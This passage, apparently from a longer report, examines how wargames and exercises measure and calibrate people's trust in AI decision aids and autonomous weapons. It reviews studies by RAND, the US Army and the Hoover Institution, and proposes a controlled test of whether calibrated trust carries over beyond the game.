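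Studies differ on how closely trust scores match behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship and others that found large gaps. In one study that found a large gap, people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, and their stated trust differed so much from their behaviour that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that trust and reliance usually rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely.

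Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Earlier researchers had found that people's general tendency to trust did not predict whether they would rely on an AI, but the ratings Srinivasan and Thomason collected after every decision did predict it. A survey at the end of a day's play would miss changes in trust from one decision to the next, and players may not remember by then how they felt about the early strikes.

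Even an accurate trust score can't show whether the trust is justified. If a player rates an aid 5.4 out of 7 and the aid is right 80% of the time, nobody can say whether 5.4 is too high. Designers could avoid this problem by asking players to predict the aid's performance in the same units as its record. Suppose a player expects 18 of the next 20 recommendations to contain correct identifications, and 16 do. The player has overestimated the aid by 10 percentage points. If the same player expects 18 to respect the commander's limit on civilian risk and only 11 do, the error is 35 points. A question about general reliability would probably not have revealed this larger error.

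### Watching what they do

Designers can record how much players rely on a system without asking them, but *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that people can make the same decision with very different levels of trust. Wargames also give players reasons to use a system they don't trust. In a tactical game at the research organisation RAND, described in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), players often sent robotic combat vehicles ahead explicitly as bait. A count of how often they used the robots would have shown a lot of reliance, but players don't need to trust a robot to use it as bait.

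In another wargame, RAND found that players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve to the other side. A player who gives a weapon full control may be trying to frighten an opponent, and may privately think the weapon is unreliable.

Checking is probably a better sign of trust than acceptance. If the artillery player opens the data behind every recommendation about trucks but never behind those about tanks, the player presumably has more doubts about the truck recommendations. The designers should attach a penalty to checking, such as the loss of a minute of game time, because players may otherwise check everything. They could also ask players to write a brief reason whenever they hand over a task or take one back. This would help distinguish bait and bluffs from trust, at least when players are honest about their motives.

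### Heart rates and facial expressions

Physiological signals appeal to researchers because players can't easily fake them and don't have to stop playing to provide them, but the signals are hard to interpret. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, people tend to trust automation more when they have lower skin conductance, which rises with sweating. But lower skin conductance also suggests that a person is calmer and has less to think about. If a player's pulse jumps when the aid recommends a strike, the player may distrust the aid, or may believe it completely and be upset about having to kill someone.

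An Army simulator study shows the difficulty. For *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020), Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues recruited 28 cadets to work in pairs. One cadet in each pair drove a simulated armed robotic vehicle and the other aimed and fired its gun, while a retired master gunner played their commander. The cadets had 100 seconds to hit each target in the first exercise and 50 in the second. They rated their trust, stress and workload, and wore wristbands that measured their pulse and skin conductance. Those who agreed also had their faces filmed.

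The shooters reported a higher workload than the drivers, and software that analysed their expressions found more happiness and contempt. Yet shooters and drivers did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the vehicle's automated driving or its automated weapon. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that the shooters' expressions may reflect the difficulty and responsibility of their job. If so, it would be wrong to interpret their contempt as distrust.

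The wristbands' software also calculated heart rates incorrectly, so the researchers recalculated them from the raw pulse signal. They did find that crews who hit targets faster in the second exercise trusted the weapon more (a correlation of −0.63 between hit time and trust). But only 12 crews provided data, and the reported p-value of 0.06 is above the usual threshold for significance.

Schaefer and colleagues conclude that researchers should combine several measures because surveys and performance scores give an incomplete picture. That seems right for a laboratory, but for most wargames, a few well-timed questions and a log of what players check would be cheaper than wristbands and easier to interpret. None of these measures captured moral trust in this study, and the commander confirmed every target before the cadets fired.

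### The Army's questionnaire for soldiers

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* describes it as a pilot centre to help the armed forces evaluate systems that use AI. An Army laboratory in New Jersey took on measuring soldiers' trust in armed AI systems. Mezzacappa and colleagues, who did this work, argue that existing questionnaires are inadequate because researchers developed them mainly with civilians or young military personnel who had little operational experience.

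They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six kinds of event:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Fought two simulated missions with different sets of equipment |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, saw live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
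| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles with simulated munitions over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or used an armed four-legged robot |

The tabletop event was the only conventional wargame. A retired general led the 13 soldiers through two situations, "Conduct an Attack" and "Seize a Foothold", in which each action prompted a reaction and then a counteraction. For each situation, the soldiers had three sets of equipment. The first had no robots, the second was what the Army might have in 2030, including 4 armed four-legged robots and 5 lethal drones, and the third was what it might have in 2040, including 8 of the robots and 10 of the drones. The soldiers filled in trust questionnaires and joined group discussions during the event.

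With 13 people, the game could show what soldiers worry about but could hardly measure small changes in trust. The comparison between 2030 and 2040 is also hard to interpret, because a soldier might feel differently about eight robots than about four without believing that the robots had become more reliable.

The new questionnaire began with the tabletop game. The researchers consulted experienced soldiers at West Point and wrote questions that let people compare an AI with a "battle buddy". The questions concerned actions that could get somebody killed, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision. Mezzacappa and colleagues don't list sparing civilians among these actions, so the questionnaire may reveal little about ethical trust as the law would define it.

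They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. For this they used answers from the force-on-force exercise, the engineering event and the virtual environment, but not from the tabletop game. They found four factors:

- following the mission plan and working properly;
- being negligent or dangerous;
- how the device compares with a soldier;
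- an odd group of positive questions about trust that counted against the factor they belonged to.

The researchers acknowledge that this version may not measure trust clearly, and they blame confusing questions, including some that asked two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a robot is accurate but dangerous can't give one sensible answer to "Is it accurate and safe?" The three events also involved only 67 soldiers in total, which is a small sample for a factor analysis. The second factor is still worth testing again, since negligence is closer than reliability to what people mean by moral trust.

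Two of the events could produce useful findings about calibration. In one, eleven members of a platoon rated a lethal drone before training, after training, after platoon missions and after company missions, which should show how their trust changed with experience. The other was a live-fire event that ended when all three drones had broken. Three groups of soldiers used drones whose success differed, so the researchers could see whether trust followed performance.

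Mezzacappa and colleagues hadn't finished analysing the data when they wrote, and said that future funding would support that work. No later results from the soldiers appear to be public as of early December 2026. CaTE published a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons in April 2025, but it isn't clear whether the centre is still active. Outside CaTE, the Pentagon has shown interest in calibrated trust too. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a Department of Defense guidebook for people who test such systems during development, includes it among the areas where testing is critical.

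### Players have little to lose

Lee and See's definition limits trust to situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. Wargames can easily make players uncertain, but making them vulnerable is much harder, because a player who shells a farmer has killed nobody, and one who lets the launchers escape is in no physical danger.

Wargames and exercises make participants vulnerable to different degrees. Someone who loses a tabletop game may feel foolish in front of a general. A soldier in a three-week force-on-force exercise can also lose sleep and the respect of the platoon, and a soldier on a live range is near a weapon that might malfunction. None of them is as vulnerable as a soldier in combat whose friends will die if the decision aid is wrong.

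This doesn't mean players always rely on machines too much. Suppose a player believes the aid when it gives a 90% probability that the trucks are launchers. If the player thinks hitting farmers is r times worse than letting real launchers go, the probability needed to justify firing is r/(r + 1), as with the commander's threshold of 0.95.

- In the game, unlawful strikes cost points, and the player acts as if r were 4. The threshold is 80%, so the player fires.
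- In combat, the player imagines the farmers' families, and r is 19. The threshold is 95%, so the player holds fire.
- In combat with the launchers about to fire on the player's own troops, r falls to 2. The threshold is 67%, so the player fires.

The player trusts the aid's estimate equally in all three cases, but the consequences of each mistake differ. Combat can make a mistake more or less serious than it is in the game, so designers can't correct for a game's low stakes by assuming that real soldiers would be, say, 10% more cautious.

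They could at least find out how much the game changes a player's standards by first asking each player how sure they would want to be before approving a strike like this in a real war. If a player who says 95% then fires repeatedly at 85%, the game has probably made the farmers' lives seem less important, and the umpires shouldn't take those decisions as evidence of over-trust.

Players also risk little by being cautious in a game. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes taking part in a Hoover Institution crisis game in Washington. The players acted as senior Chinese officials and had to decide, among other things, whether to turn on an AI system that coordinated the defences of a group of warships. The organisers told them it had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group kept a human in control of firing, however dangerous the crisis became. Officials with real ships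 under attack might do the same, but they would risk losing a ship by responding more slowly.

### Players learn the designers' assumptions

An experienced wargame player knows how the game's weapons behave, but the designers had to invent that behaviour for any weapon that doesn't exist yet.

For example, Tarraf and colleagues at RAND built a tactical game by changing the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame and its engagement statistics, the numbers that determine what happens when units fight. They added remotely operated combat vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and vehicles with AI that improved the crew's awareness of the battlefield. American and Russian companies then fought two games, one with ordinary equipment and one with the new systems.

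Players on both sides discussed what the systems could and couldn't do, and changed how they used them accordingly. They learned, for example, that an enemy could easily exploit weaknesses in remotely operated vehicles, under rules that allowed countermeasures such as jamming. These lessons are good if the rules are right. But Tarraf and colleagues (2025) explain in the journal version of the study that some of the vehicles could find, identify and attack targets without human intervention, which was beyond anything the Army then envisaged.

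Suppose an autonomous vehicle in a wargame identifies its target correctly unless the player rolls a 1 on a six-sided die. Its success rate is 5/6, or about 83%, and after 60 rolls an attentive player will have learned to expect roughly that. If the real vehicle is right only 65% of the time, the player's trust will match the dice but exceed the weapon's reliability by 18 percentage points. Learning more from the game will make the player more confident in the wrong estimate.

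In the CDA Institute's *On the Advantages of Incorporating AI Systems into Wargames*, RAND researcher Sean Barnett seems comfortable with this division of labour. He explains that designers set the conditions and capabilities and then let players use them, often with unexpected results. That is a sensible approach for exploring tactics or working out what to ask engineers to build, which was RAND's purpose. It is riskier when the aim is to teach people how far to trust a particular weapon. Assumptions in the code of computer models are harder to inspect than printed rules, and War on the Rocks warns that they can create an illusion of precision and make people too confident in a game's results.

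Designers could label every number as a test result, an expert's estimate or a guess. They could also run the same battle twice, with the vehicle right 83% of the time in one version and 65% in the other, without telling players which version they are playing. Players would then have to notice how well the vehicle was doing, as they would in a war.

### Telling players how accurate a weapon is

The Hoover game gives some evidence on whether a stated accuracy affects what players do. In an earlier version, described in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 experts with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence and academia played senior American officials in 48 teams. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats were harassing a US aircraft carrier's escorts near Taiwan, and the carrier group's commander wanted to turn on a new AI defence system.

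The organisers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, and others 95–99%. They also varied whether the crew had basic or extensive training with it. Each team then recommended orders for the ships. The team could let the AI choose targets and fire, let the AI choose targets but have a person fire, leave both jobs to people, or hold fire in various circumstances.

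Neither the stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on what teams recommended. In the second half of the game, the system killed Chinese militiamen by mistake, and the teams had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. China's intentions did affect the teams' choices.

The experiment can't establish that players don't care how accurate a weapon is. The 214 experts provided only 48 sets of decisions, because each team decided together. If about 24 teams received each accuracy figure, an effect would have to be very large, such as a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams choosing a given order, for the game to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

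The teams may also have thought that neither figure was good enough. In 200 assessments, a system that is right 95–99% of the time makes 2 to 10 mistakes, and one that is right 70–85% of the time makes 30 to 60. Even two could be too many with a possible war against China at stake. The players also only read about the accuracy, while the participants in Scielzo and Lin's simulator saw for themselves whether the advice was right. Those participants trusted the advice more in missions where it was accurate or started out accurate.

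The game is also limited as a test of trust because Lamparth and colleagues recorded players' orders and backgrounds but did not report a measure of how much anyone trusted the system. The president in the game also activated the weapon regardless of the team's advice, so cautious and reckless teams faced the same disaster. That makes sense in a game about managing a crisis, because every team faces the same second move, but players in a game meant to calibrate trust need to see that their decisions about the machine affect what it does.

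Replacing people with AI players would provide more data, because AI players can play hundreds of games overnight. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with three OpenAI models, and the stated accuracy made no significant difference to them either. But the models behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". Today's models are far more capable and might play these roles better. Even so, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games played by language models provide data about language models, not about human behaviour. Such games could still help designers find mistakes in the rules before the human players arrive.

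### What a test of transfer would need

Nobody appears to have tested whether calibrating players' trust in a wargame changes how they use autonomous weapons and decision aids afterwards. The Army's programme moved from a tabletop to live fire, but mainly to refine the equipment and methods. Its head counts for the six events add up to exactly 114, which suggests that different soldiers took part in each.

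A reasonable test could go like this:

1. Every player judges 40 recommendations from an aid. The designers know that 20 are wrong, and they include both bad advice to fire and bad advice to hold fire. This gives each player's over-reliance and under-reliance at the start.
2. The organisers randomly assign half the players to a game with the calibration method, such as an ethical score with reasons. The others play the same game with the same aid for the same length of time, but without the method.
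3. Both groups predict how often the aid will identify targets correctly and, separately, how often its advice will respect the limits on civilian harm. They also rate how honest they think its makers are.
4. A month later, both groups use a different aid with different faults. The people scoring them don't know who was in which group.
5. Some players from each group then take part in a field exercise with simulated munitions, real equipment, planted bad advice and actors playing farmers.

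The comparison group is needed because people may improve simply by spending a day with an aid. Players are tested on a different aid because they should carry over the ability to tell good advice from bad, not their level of trust in the first aid. If the aid in the game was right 80% of the time and the new one is right 60% of the time, a player who keeps the same level of trust will trust the new one too much.

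Suppose two players each receive 100 recommendations from the new aid, 60 right and 40 wrong. One player accepts 80% of them regardless of whether they are right, while the other has learned what to check.

| What the player brought from the game | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level of trust | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 56 |
| The ability to tell cases apart | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 86 |

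A survey might not reveal the first player's problem, because that player could report the same trust as at the end of the game, which would make the training seem to have lasted.

The new aid should differ from the first in the kinds of faults it has, as well as how many. If the first aid mistook farm trucks for launchers, the second might identify vehicles well but underestimate how many people are indoors. A player who had learned only to double-check trucks would then check the wrong thing, while one who had learned to ask what the aid can't detect might think to check the grain store for people.

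The field exercise would be the hardest part to run. In the Army's live-fire event, the armed four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers prepared its weapon and completed a round of practice. Trust ratings after such an event would reflect the breakdowns more than anything the soldiers had learned in a game. Testing a decision aid would be easier than testing a robot, since the organisers could plant bad advice in software without exposing anyone to a faulty weapon.

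Even a good result in a field exercise wouldn't show whether the effect carries over to combat, and researchers can't test that by planting bad advice in a real war. They could compare the records of units that had and hadn't played the game, including which recommendations each unit accepted and how long it spent checking them. Investigators might establish what a unit hit in some of its strikes, but they could rarely establish what it would have hit in the strikes it refused. If a commander rejects the aid's advice and the three trucks drive away, nobody may learn whether they were launchers.
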